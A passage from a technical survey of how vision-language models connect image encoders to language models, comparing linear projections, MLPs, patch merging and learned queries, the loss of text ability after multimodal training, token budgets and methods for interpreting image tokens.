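PaliGemma's projection starts at zero, so $W^\top g_j = 0$ and the encoder receives no gradient in the first step. This protection is brief. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, leaving the bias aside, $W = -\eta\sum_i g_i z_i^\top$, and the next gradient at a patch feature is

$$W^\top g'_j = -\eta \sum_i (g_i^\top g'_j)\, z_i.$$

The sum runs over the image tokens in the first batch, and $g'_j$ is the new gradient at token $j$. The sum is small, but a small gradient can still produce a large update, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient by its recent size.

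Beyer and colleagues therefore limited the encoder's learning rate directly, with a slow linear warm-up. If the rate rises from zero to $\eta$ over $S$ steps, the rates in the first $k$ steps add up to about $\eta k^2/(2S)$, compared with $\eta k$ at the full rate. A tenth of the way through the warm-up, this sum is only a twentieth of what it would be at the full rate, so the projection has time to become useful before the encoder changes much.

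LLaVA avoids the problem by keeping its encoder frozen. Its first training stage similarly protects the language model, Vicuna, whose weights change only after the projection matrix produces usable image tokens.

Beyer and colleagues tested whether training every part of the model was worthwhile, using shorter runs of 100 million examples followed by fine-tuning on each benchmark task. Freezing the encoder made no difference to the final scores, although training it improved the model's predictions on tasks that require spatial understanding. Freezing the language model made the results significantly worse. The average score was 70.7 when only the linear projection was trained, compared with 77.2 when everything was trained. Fine-tuning updated the language model in both cases, but did not make up for the earlier restriction. Replacing any pretrained part with random weights was much more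 harmful.

### Where the learning happens

Xu and colleagues tested more directly which part of the model learns in the second stage. They took a LLaVA-type model whose connector, a two-layer MLP, had finished its first stage of training, and trained the connector, the language model or both on their 187 tasks. They also took the model with both parts trained and put the first-stage connector back without retraining. MME is a broad test of perception and reasoning scored in points, and POPE tests object recognition.

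| Parts trained in the second stage | MMBench | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.0 | 936 | 51.9 |
| Connector only | 52.4 | 1,107 | 83.3 |
| Language model only | 69.2 | 1,496 | 85.6 |
| Both | 69.8 | 1,538 | 85.9 |
| Both, with the first-stage connector put back | 68.0 | 1,403 | 84.0 |

Training the language model alone did almost as well as training it together with the connector. Restoring the first-stage connector after the second stage preserved 97% of the MMBench score and 91% of the MME score. Most of the second-stage learning therefore happened in the language model, which learned to better use image tokens that the first-stage connector could already produce.

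How much training the language model helps depends on the task. Training only the connector gave 92% of the improvement from training both the connector and the language model on POPE, but only 30% on MMBench. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, and answering them may require little more than a suitable input to the frozen language model.

Xu and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.99 between the connector's weights before and after the second stage. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because fine-tuning at a low learning rate typically leaves weights close to their starting values. The language model's weights might well show a similar correlation, despite all the model learned in that stage.

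Newer evidence supports this. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught the fully trained model LLaVA-OneVision five tasks in sequence: identifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text and reading clocks. They measured the average gain on each task just after training on it, and the change on eight other image benchmarks after the last task.

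| Part trained | Gain on the new task | Change on other image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention matrices of the language model | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| First part of the feed-forward networks | +30.5 | −2.1 |

The connector had already had extensive training, so it perhaps had little left to learn. But the last two rows show that most of the new learning can happen without the loss of old abilities.

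Much of the loss also seems to come from a change in how the model tends to respond. After training on counting, one version described a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". Scores on other benchmarks tended to be lower the more probable number words became in captions (a rank correlation of 0.84). Some lost abilities returned when the model trained on the next task, which suggests that training had not erased them.

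### What happens to text

Those benchmarks all use images, so measuring any loss of text ability requires comparing the finished model with the original language model on questions without images. The results of Frozen's fine-tuned variant were an early warning in 2021. Two years later, the smallest version of Google's PaLM-E lost 87% of its language model's performance on a set of text-generation tasks, while the largest lost only about 4%. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) cites the 87% loss as a particular concern for small models. The study applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to nine language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Five lost text ability overall, and four gained. Scores for predicting the last word of a passage always suffered more than scores on the multiple-choice tests of understanding.

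Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) give the most detailed recent measurements in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*. They extracted the language model from each of six released vision-language models and compared it with a text-only counterpart. IFEval tests whether a response obeys exact instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

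| Vision-language model | Text-only counterpart | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 | −11.9 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 | −12.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 | −14.3 | −2.1 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B | −18.7 | −42.7 | 0.0 |

The models retained their knowledge well but became worse at following exact instructions, which a developer who checked only MMLU would miss. The text-only model used for comparison was not always the one from which training had started, so other differences in training may account for part of each gap.

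Choi and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained one copy on LLaVA-1.5's second-stage data and another on text instructions, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. IFEval accuracy fell from 59.9% to 43.6% in the first copy and to 55.8% in the second. The first copy had already fallen to 36.8% after 1,000 of the 10,000 steps.

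It is less clear that the images themselves cause the loss, because the two datasets also differ in their kinds of questions and answers. *Vision-Flan* shows how strongly short answers in the training data can affect a model's style. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 2-Chat 7B became markedly worse at following instructions after training on LLaVA's instruction data, but one of two versions fine-tuned without images also got worse. Fine-tuning that neglects exact instructions may therefore cause some of the loss, even without images.

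Choi and colleagues propose a more specific cause. Many attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, put most of their attention on one early position that carries little content, called an attention sink. This keeps attention from spreading over irrelevant tokens. Fine-tuning on images can disturb the sink. To estimate how vulnerable a language model is, they measure the share of attention $a$ that goes to the strongest position and take the median of

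$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

over the heads and text positions in the last ten or so layers, before any training on images. The result was 2.36 for Qwen3-8B, 1.18 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.24 for Olmo-3, which corresponds to attention shares of 91%, 76% and 56%. Across the six pairs, a stronger sink went with a smaller loss on IFEval (a rank correlation of 0.97), and across 17 pairs the correlation was 0.88.

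This is a quick way to choose a language model, taking about eight seconds on one GPU, but it is less convincing as an explanation. In the controlled run, IFEval accuracy fell most while the sink was getting slightly stronger, then partly recovered as the sink weakened. Thirteen of the 17 pairs also use Qwen models, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between model generations.

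Reinforcement learning on images can do similar harm. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports that this training lowered scores on two text-only mathematics tests. Giving separate rewards for perception and reasoning made the drop smaller.

### Limiting the damage

**Mixing in text.** Developers often add text-only examples to the second stage, which means using fewer image examples for the same compute. The controlled run above makes it plausible that this helps, since text instructions did much less harm, but it did not test a mixture. Image questions that rely heavily on language are not an adequate substitute. In *LinguDistill*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) continued training a 460-million-parameter vision-language model, and its average score on text-only tests fell from 0.444 to 0.382. When they used only language-heavy image data, it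 still fell to 0.384.

They recovered the lost text performance by using the original language model as a teacher. On language-heavy examples, they also trained the vision-language model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher could take the image into account because it used the keys and values that the vision-language model had computed. The text average returned to 0.444, but the average on documents and text in images was 0.557, compared with 0.592 after ordinary training.

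Srivastava and colleagues tested soft targets, which move a small share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the correct token to the rest of the vocabulary. Training then pushes the model's probability for the correct token towards $1-\alpha$ instead of 1. They also tried low-rank updates and combinations of methods. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the best method scored 8 points higher than the standard recipe on text generation and 2 higher on understanding, with almost the same accuracy on images.

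**Low-rank updates.** LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W_0 + BA.$$

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 weights, 0.8% of the original number. Software that keeps them separate from the original weights can switch them off when there is no image, which recovers the original model exactly. When switched on, even a low-rank update can have a large effect. Colasurdo (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, applied LoRA to Janus-Pro-7B, which both interprets and generates images. One run left general text ability intact, but three in a row raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. Adding a constraint on the outputs that were not being trained prevented this, but cutting the learning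 rate to a fifth did not.

A frozen language model behaves as before on text-only input, with nothing to switch off. Freezing only part of it is a compromise. Training just the attention matrices worked well for LLaVA-OneVision, but in LLaVA-NeXT it still lowered scores on the other image benchmarks by 7.7 points, and Zhu and colleagues did not test text-only abilities.

Damage to the language model is harder to repair after training. Choi and colleagues tried seven ways of merging the original language model's weights back into Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. None restored Qwen2.5-VL's lost ability to follow instructions, and most made it worse. It is safer to test text ability during the second stage of training, along with refusals of harmful requests, which fine-tuning can also erode.

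| What is trained | What it buys | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Connector only | Low cost and unchanged behaviour on text alone | Weaker use of images: 52.4 against 69.8 on MMBench in Xu and colleagues' test |
| Connector and whole language model | Much better answers to varied questions about images | Loss of exact instruction following, by 1.8 to 18.7 points in Choi and colleagues' comparisons |
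| Connector and low-rank updates | Far fewer trained weights, and an update that software can switch off for text | Severe damage after repeated runs, as in Colasurdo's experiment |
| Attention matrices of the language model only | Most of the gain on new image tasks, with little loss on others in LLaVA-OneVision | Larger losses in some models, and an unknown effect on text |
| Everything, including the encoder | Better predictions on spatial tasks in PaliGemma | Early damage to the encoder without a warm-up, as well as the risks to text |

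## Choosing between a linear projection and a larger connector

A linear projection applies the same matrix to every patch and produces one image token per patch. Larger connectors add nonlinear processing, combine patches so that the language model has fewer tokens to process, or do both. Results since 2023 differ on how much a larger connector helps, partly because the studies trained different parts of the model and used different numbers of image tokens.

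### How each connector computes its output

**Two-layer MLP.** For the feature vector $z_i$ of patch $i$, the MLP computes

$$h_i = W_2\,\phi(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The nonlinearity lets the effect of one feature depend on another. Suppose $x$ is 1 if a patch has stripes, $y$ is 1 if it shows part of a horse-shaped animal, and both are otherwise 0. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0, x+y-1)$ is 1 only when both are present, so the second layer can add a "zebra" direction in exactly that case. A linear projection can only add one direction for stripes and another for the horse shape, and the language model has to combine them.

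**Patch merging.** The connector joins the vectors of a 2-by-2 block of patches end to end before projecting them. With a single matrix this gives

$$h = W\begin{pmatrix}z_1\\z_2\\z_3\\z_4\end{pmatrix}+b = W^{(1)}z_1+W^{(2)}z_2+W^{(3)}z_3+W^{(4)}z_4+b,$$

where $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(4)}$ are the four parts of $W$. Average pooling is the special case in which all four parts are equal. Separate parts let the image token record which corner a feature came from, which an average cannot do. Most models that merge patches use an MLP in place of the single matrix.

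Honeybee, a 2024 model, introduced the **convolutional abstractor**. This connector first applies convolutions, which replace each patch vector with a learned weighted sum of the vectors around it, using the same weights everywhere in the image. It then averages the results within blocks and applies more convolutions. Unlike plain merging, the first convolutions let information pass between blocks before the averaging.

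**Learned queries.** The connector has a fixed set of trained vectors $q_1,\dots,q_Q$, called queries, which are the same for every image. Each query takes a weighted average over all $N$ patches:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top K z_j/\sqrt{c})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i^\top K z_{j'}/\sqrt{c})},\qquad h_i = T\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}\,V z_j\Big).$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are trained matrices, $c$ is the length of a query, and $T$ is a final projection to the language model's width. The number of image tokens is always $Q$, whatever the image size. Reordering the patch vectors doesn't change the sums, so the output contains information about location only if the patch vectors do.

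Flamingo's resampler works this way and produces 64 vectors. BLIP-2's Q-Former is a small transformer with 32 queries, and its developers trained it on several image-text tasks before connecting it to a language model, as Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLaVA-UHD v4*. Idefics2 also uses a resampler, according to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025).

*A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer connector that clusters similar patches, so the number of tokens depends on the image. For each patch, the connector counts the other patches whose similarity to it passes a threshold. It takes the patch with the most such neighbours as the centre of a cluster, removes that patch and its neighbours, and repeats until no patches are left. Each patch then joins its most similar centre, and attention within each cluster produces one image token.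 A crowded street therefore gets more tokens than a plain sky. Users can change the threshold after training to trade detail for speed.

**Mixtures of word embeddings.** In LangBridge, a connector from Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025), an MLP and a further linear layer turn each patch vector into a probability $p_k$ for each of 19,200 common vocabulary entries. The image token is the weighted average of their embeddings $e_k$:

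$$h=\sum_{k} p_k\,e_k.$$

An image token's norm therefore cannot exceed the largest norm among these word embeddings, which prevents the very large norms that other connectors produce. AlignVLM, also from 2025, uses the same idea.

The weights refer to words, not to directions in one model's space, so the same connector can work with another language model whose vocabulary has those words, once $e_k$ is replaced with the new model's embeddings. Liao and colleagues report that a connector trained with Qwen2-0.5B stayed competitive when they reused it with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Reuse saves only part of the training time, because each new language model still went through the second training stage. For LLaVA-1.5, the first stage took about 6 of 26 hours.

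**Injection into several layers.** Flamingo's added cross-attention layers update the text vectors $x$ using the image features $Z$:

$$x' = x+\tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(x,Z).$$

The trained number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so at first the language model behaves as it did before the new layers were added. The layers bring many weights and a lot of computation, and *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) gives the extra computation as the reason recent models use this design less. Qwen3-VL's DeepStack needs less computation because it adds features to image positions already in the sequence.

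### The token budget

Doubling an image's side length quadruples the number of patches, and merging patches in 2-by-2 blocks divides that number by four. The table gives the number of image tokens for 14-pixel patches.

| Image side in pixels | One token per patch | After 2-by-2 merging | After 4-by-4 merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 256 | 64 | 16 |
| 336 | 576 | 144 | 36 |
| 448 | 1,024 | 256 | 64 |
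| 896 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |

Going from 224 to 896 pixels without merging tokens multiplies most of the language model's work on the image by 16, and the number of token pairs that attention compares by 256. For each token, Vicuna-7B stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each in every one of its 32 layers, which takes about half a megabyte at 16 bits per number. The memory needed for an image therefore grows from about 0.13 gigabytes at 224 pixels to about 2.1 gigabytes at 896. Newer language models often share keys and values between attention heads and need less memory.

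The benefit of higher resolution depends on the task. After fine-tuning on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, PaliGemma scored 43.7 at 224 pixels, 78.0 at 448 and 84.8 at 896. On GQA, which asks about everyday scenes, it scored 65.6 at 224 pixels and 67.0 at 448.

A larger image gives the language model both more detail and more tokens to compute with. Beyer and colleagues separated the two effects by shrinking images to 224 pixels and enlarging them again to 448, which gave the model 1,024 image tokens but only the detail of the smaller image. On tasks that benefit from resolution, this produced about half of the improvement seen with true 448-pixel images, so extra tokens can help even when they carry no extra information.

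If the number of tokens is limited, using a higher-resolution image and merging its patches seems better than using a lower-resolution image with one token per patch. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Preserve or To Compress*, trained LLaVA-1.5-style models with different connectors and resolutions. With average pooling to 144 tokens, the score on fine-detail tasks rose from 53.5 at 224 pixels to 64.8 at 448. An MLP with all 256 tokens of a 224-pixel image scored 53.8. The pooled model at 448 pixels also scored higher on whole-image perception and reasoning, though by smaller margins.

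Merging image features after the encoder doesn't reduce the encoder's own computation. Fang and colleagues therefore merged 2-by-2 blocks of features after the sixth encoder layer and again after the last. This cut the encoder's computation by 56% compared with doing all the merging at the end, and average accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of that version at each of five amounts of training data. Merging after the third layer instead of the sixth brought average accuracy below 40, compared with about 70 for the other versions. Apparently, the earliest layers hadn't yet produced features that could be merged without a large loss of accuracy.

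Developers also disagree about whether to cut large images into pieces. Fang and colleagues' model scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher on average when it encoded the pieces separately, along with a small version of the whole image, than when it encoded the image in one pass. Beyer and colleagues found that four separate 224-pixel windows did worse in PaliGemma than a single 448-pixel image. However, they had trained the single-image version further at 448 pixels, and they didn't include an overview of the whole image with the windows.

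### Linear projection or MLP

Four studies report results for both connectors. In 2023, Liu and colleagues replaced LLaVA's linear projection with an MLP partway through a series of improvements, so the row just above the MLP in their table gives the results for the linear version. In 2024, Beyer and colleagues tried both connectors in PaliGemma, first training the full model and then training only the connector.

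Also in 2024, *Xmodel-VLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues) compared connectors for a language model of 1.1 billion parameters, with 144 image tokens. The most recent comparison, *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026), trained connectors on captions while keeping both Vicuna-7B and the image-only encoder DINOv2 frozen.

| Study | Language model | Test | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion, trained | GQA | 46.8 | 47.3 |
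| | | MME | 1,323.8 | 1,355.2 |
| | | MM-Vet (open-ended answers) | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| Beyer and colleagues | 2 billion, trained throughout | Average over tasks | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| | 2 billion, frozen until fine-tuning | Average over tasks | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | 1.1 billion, trained | GQA | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| | | TextVQA | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| | | MMBench | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| | | ScienceQA, with images | 31.6 | 49.2 |
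| Shen and colleagues | 7 billion, frozen | COCO captions (CIDEr × 100) | 28.6 | 46.9 |
| | | COCO-QA (short answers) | 21.3 | 33.5 |

In LLaVA-1.5, the MLP improved scores slightly on all three tests, but the choice of data mattered more. The MLP raised the GQA score by 0.5 points, while the next change, adding training questions about outside knowledge and text in images, raised it by 2.7.

For PaliGemma, the 0.1-point difference between the linear projection and the MLP is too small to matter. The linear projection's one-point lead with a frozen language model might be real, since repeated runs typically varied by less than half a point on a single task. Beyer and colleagues chose the linear projection because the MLP offered no clear advantage.

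The large gaps in *Xmodel-VLM* are less reliable than they look. A ScienceQA score of 31.6 is below the roughly 40% expected from guessing, so the cause is probably something other than poor vision, such as the answer format. Another connector scored 53.6 on ScienceQA with 576 image tokens, 42.8 with 288 and 53.3 with 144, and there is no obvious reason for the drop at 288. The paper also reports two different MMBench scores, 52.0 and 48.5, for the same combination of language model, connector and token count. Noise of this size could account for much of the 6.4-point gap between the linear projection and the MLP. The gains of 0.9 on GQA and 1.4 on TextVQA are closer to what LLaVA-1.5 showed.

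The gap that Shen and colleagues found is unlikely to be noise, because it appears on several measures. With the linear projection, 21.6% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with 11.3% with the MLP. But the researchers used both connectors as baselines for their own method, and may not have tuned them equally well.

Lin and colleagues also found that the MLP performed better than a linear projection at 224 and 336 pixels. At 448 pixels the two performed equally well on fine detail, but the linear projection did much worse on reasoning. An MLP is usually at least as good as a linear projection, and the clearest exception is PaliGemma with a frozen language model.

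### Merging, convolutions and learned queries

Apple's *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument that the type of connector hardly matters. It compared average pooling, learned queries and a convolutional abstractor, using 64 or 144 image tokens, images of 224 or 336 pixels, and a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. More tokens and higher resolution improved the results, but the three connectors worked about equally well, and none was consistently best. All three compress the image, and the comparison did not include a connector that keeps every patch, so it does not show whether compression itself worsens the results.

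Lin and colleagues included an MLP that keeps every patch and also found larger differences among the compressing connectors. They used CLIP and Llama 2, updated the language model with LoRA, and trained on about 1.2 million examples.

| Connector | Resolution | Image tokens | Whole image | Fine detail | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 336 | 576 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| Average pooling | 336 | 144 | 74.5 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
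| Convolutional abstractor | 336 | 144 | 74.1 | 63.1 | 59.4 |
| Q-Former | 336 | 144 | 68.0 | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| MLP | 448 | 1,024 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 60.4 |
| Average pooling | 448 | 144 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| Convolutional abstractor | 448 | 144 | 73.1 | 62.6 | 60.3 |
| Q-Former | 448 | 144 | 69.6 | 52.8 | 57.0 |

At 448 pixels, average pooling used one seventh as many tokens as the MLP and scored within 1.3 points of it on every group of tasks. Training with the convolutional abstractor took 9.4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 23 for the MLP. The Q-Former scored lowest in every column, and its training loss fell more slowly than the others'. Lin and colleagues suspect it needed more data, and point out that InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former, had about 130 million training examples.

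In May 2026, Fang and colleagues tested this with more data and equal numbers of tokens. They connected SigLIP 2 to a Qwen3 language model through either a resampler or an MLP applied after patch merging. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

| Share of tokens kept | Training examples | Resampler | Merging and MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4 million | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| One quarter | 8 million | 66.6 | 73.3 |
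| One sixteenth | 4 million | 67.5 | 68.2 |
| One sixteenth | 8 million | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| One sixteenth | 16 million | 72.1 | 72.5 |

Merging performed better in every setting. Fang and colleagues write that the gap narrows as the data grows, but their results only partly support this. With a quarter of the tokens, the gap grew from 3.3 to 6.7 points when they doubled the data. With a sixteenth, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points and then fell to 0.4.

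The resampler also did no better with four times as many tokens, and with 8 million examples it did worse. Shen and colleagues saw something similar with frozen models, where the caption score fell from 26.3 with 32 queries to 19.4 with 64. Extra queries let the connector carry more information, but it still has to learn what each one should extract, whereas merging assigns each token a part of the image from the start.

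In the frozen comparison, merging followed by an MLP had the highest caption score of the standard connectors, 51.1 with 144 tokens. The convolutional abstractor scored 23.0 on captions but had the highest POPE accuracy of the group, 73.9% compared with 57.2% for merging. So a ranking from one benchmark may not carry over to another.

Very few image tokens are enough for some tests. A LLaVA-1.5-style model with the clustering connector scored 64.2 on MMBench using an average of 13.5 image tokens, while the usual MLP scored 64.3 using 576. The gap was larger on TextVQA, where the clustering connector scored 55.4 and the MLP 58.2. Lee, Jeong and colleagues found that the MLP's image tokens resemble one another much more than text tokens do, with an average cosine similarity of 0.38 compared with 0.04, so many of them are probably redundant.

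Some benchmarks also require little visual information. In *Xmodel-VLM*, using one image token instead of 576 lowered the score from 86.9 to 79.2 on POPE and from 40.3 to 27.5 on TextVQA. A developer who tested compression only on object recognition could easily miss a serious loss in the model's ability to read text in images.

### Why the findings disagree

**Training the language model.** If the language model continues to train, its own nonlinear layers can make up for the connector being linear. This is consistent with the small differences between linear and MLP connectors in LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma. One would expect an MLP to help more when the language model is frozen. It did in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but not in PaliGemma's.

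The vision encoders may explain this difference. PaliGemma's SigLIP was trained on text as well as images, unlike DINOv2, so its features may already separate the things that words distinguish in a form that a single matrix can use. LiMBeR's single matrix from CLIP also scored higher on captioning (54.9) than any of the standard connectors from DINOv2, though the training differed in other ways. PaliGemma's later fine-tuning may have hidden a difference between its connectors. A direct test would train linear and MLP connectors on both encoders with the same frozen language model.

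PaliGemma's language model has only 2 billion parameters and gained nothing from an MLP. A small language model might still benefit more from an MLP because it has less capacity to spare, but size alone cannot explain the results in *Xmodel-VLM*. The amount of training is another possible cause, since PaliGemma's connector comparison used about a hundred times as many examples as a LLaVA-style recipe.

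The choice of language model can matter much more than the choice of connector. When Xu, Liu and colleagues replaced their 1.1-billion-parameter language model with the 4-billion-parameter Phi-3, their MMBench score rose from 48.5 to 65.8 and their TextVQA score from 38.9 to 51.3. When Lee and colleagues applied their recipe for GLM-5.2 to the newer GLM-5.3, the gain from images on MMMU-Pro rose from 14.5 to 21.0 points, although the two evaluations used somewhat different settings.

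**Token count.** Many comparisons change the connector and the number of tokens together. The frozen-model study used 576 tokens for its linear projection and 32 or 64 for its learned queries, so the queries' low scores may come partly from having fewer tokens. *MM1* and *LLaVA-UHD v4* compared connectors at equal token counts, and both found small differences when compression was strong. The large differences in *LLaVA-UHD v4* appeared with more tokens, where preserving the image's layout seems to matter more.

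Learned queries did poorly when trained on about a million examples, but nearly caught up under strong compression when trained on 16 million. *MM1* found no clear winner among connectors, and it drew on a collection of more than two billion image-text pairs. This supports the view that a resampler mostly needs more training, but Fang and colleagues' results with a quarter of the tokens show that doubling the data is not always enough.

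### A procedure for choosing

1. **Set the resolution by the smallest detail that matters.** For everyday photographs, 224 or 336 pixels may be enough. For documents and charts, start at 448 and test whether 896 is worth four times the tokens.
2. **Count the tokens for a whole prompt, including all its images.** If there are too many, merge 2-by-2 blocks before lowering the resolution. Test reading before merging further. In *LLaVA-UHD v4*, going from a quarter to a sixteenth of the tokens lowered the score on a text-recognition benchmark from 83.6 to 79.1 with 8 million training examples.
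3. **Start with a linear projection if the encoder learned from text and the language model will train too.** Train an MLP for comparison, with the same data and number of tokens. Run each at least twice, and switch only if the MLP's lead is larger than the variation between runs.
4. **Start with an MLP if the encoder learned from images alone and the language model stays frozen.** If the encoder learned from text, try both, since PaliGemma's result favours the simpler connector.
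5. **Use learned queries only if the number of tokens must be small and fixed,** as it might for long videos, and if millions of training examples are available. Average pooling to the same number of tokens is a cheap baseline that the queries should beat.
6. **Consider a vocabulary mixture if one encoder has to serve several language models.** For a single language model, the evidence gives little reason to prefer it to an MLP.
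7. **Add cross-attention layers only if the image must stay out of the text sequence.** They cost more, and none of these comparisons tests them against a projection with the same encoder, language model and data.

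## Checking what the projection passes on

Comparing a model's scores with and without images shows whether the connector passes on anything useful, but not what it passes on. Suppose a model miscounts the chairs in a photograph. The encoder may never have recorded the number, the projection may have left it in a form the language model can't easily use, or the language model may not have used it. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the image tokens at the connector's output and after each layer of the language model.

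### Five ways to examine an image token

In the formulas below, $h_\ell$ is the vector at one image position after layer $\ell$ of the language model, and $h_0$ is the connector's output.

**Nearest vocabulary embedding.** The simplest method looks for words whose embeddings point in a similar direction. If $e_k$ is the embedding of vocabulary entry $k$, its score is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(h_\ell, e_k)=\frac{h_\ell^\top e_k}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert e_k\rVert}.$$

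The few entries with the highest scores serve as a description of the patch. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of the image tokens' large norms.

**Logit lens.** A language model computes its logits with an output matrix that has one row $u_k$ for each vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$s_k = u_k^\top h_\ell.$$

After a softmax, plotting the probability of "cat" for every patch gives a map of where the image tokens are most associated with cats.

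The output matrix is used to predict the next word, so the top entry may be a likely continuation rather than a description. *LatentLens* gives an example in which the logit lens returned "potato" for an image patch showing the word "couch".

**Nearest contextual representation.** A word's vector changes as it passes through the layers and takes in information from the rest of the sentence. The LatentLens method compares image tokens with these later vectors instead of with the embedding table. Its developers ran 2.99 million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the vectors $r_{j,t}^{(\ell')}$ for token $t$ of description $j$ at eight layers $\ell'$. For a given image token, the method finds the stored vectors with the highest

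$$\cos\big(h_\ell,\, r_{j,t}^{(\ell')}\big).$$

The layers $\ell$ and $\ell'$ can differ. Each match comes with the phrase it came from, so a patch of a church tower might match "clocks" in a description of a stone tower with gold clocks. Storing the vectors takes about 26 gigabytes for each language model, but in a test on three models, 1% of the collection worked nearly as well.

**Jacobian lens.** This method takes into account what the remaining layers do to a vector. For each word, it calculates how the word's final logit would change with a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$, and averages the result over many images:

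$$v_{k,\ell}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\,(u_k^\top h_{\text{final}})}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad s_k=v_{k,\ell}^\top h_\ell.$$

A toy model with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can differ from the logit lens. Suppose the remaining layers only rotate each vector by a quarter turn:

$$h_{\text{final}}=Rh_\ell,\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the output row for "dog" be $u=(1,0)$ and the image token at layer $\ell$ be $h_\ell=(0,1)$. The final vector is $(1,0)$, so the final logit for "dog" is 1. The logit lens at layer $\ell$ gives $u^\top h_\ell=0$, which seems to show no sign of a dog. The Jacobian direction, $R^\top u=(0,1)$, gives a score of 1 at the same layer, matching the final logit. Real layers are not linear, so for them the average derivative is only an approximation.

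A **linear probe** is a small classifier trained on labelled patches. It predicts the probability that a patch has some property as $\sigma(w^\top h_\ell+c)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $c$ are learned in training. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random patch with the property scores higher than a random patch without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

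For a linear projection, a probe on the image tokens is also a probe on the encoder's features:

$$w^\top(Wz+b)+c=(W^\top w)^\top z+(w^\top b+c).$$

The projection therefore cannot make a property linearly separable unless it already was in the encoder's features. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, the projection cannot destroy linear separability either, because for any probe direction $a$ on the features there is a $w$ with $W^\top w=a$. An MLP connector can both create and destroy linear separability.

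### How many image tokens resemble text

*LatentLens* tested 15 vision-language models. For nine of them, the researchers trained an MLP connector to join one of three frozen encoders to one of three frozen language models. The other six were released models. GPT-5 looked at sampled patches and counted a token as interpretable if at least one of its top five words fitted the patch. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the nearest vocabulary embedding and 24% with the logit lens.

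The standard for a match was generous, since a word counted if it described something visible in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5's judgments matched the researchers' labels in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. It classed only about 12% of tokens as interpretable after the first 100 steps of training one connector, so it was not accepting every word.

The average also hides large differences. The share was 86% for Molmo-7B-D but only 33 to 35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

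To see what the result depends on, the researchers retrained the connector between CLIP and the language model OLMo-7B, changing one thing at a time. In the original version, 72.3% of tokens were interpretable.

| Change | Interpretable tokens (percentage points) | Top-five words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 | 1.8 |
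| Language model trained too | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Answering only "top" or "bottom" | −34.2 | 0.0 |

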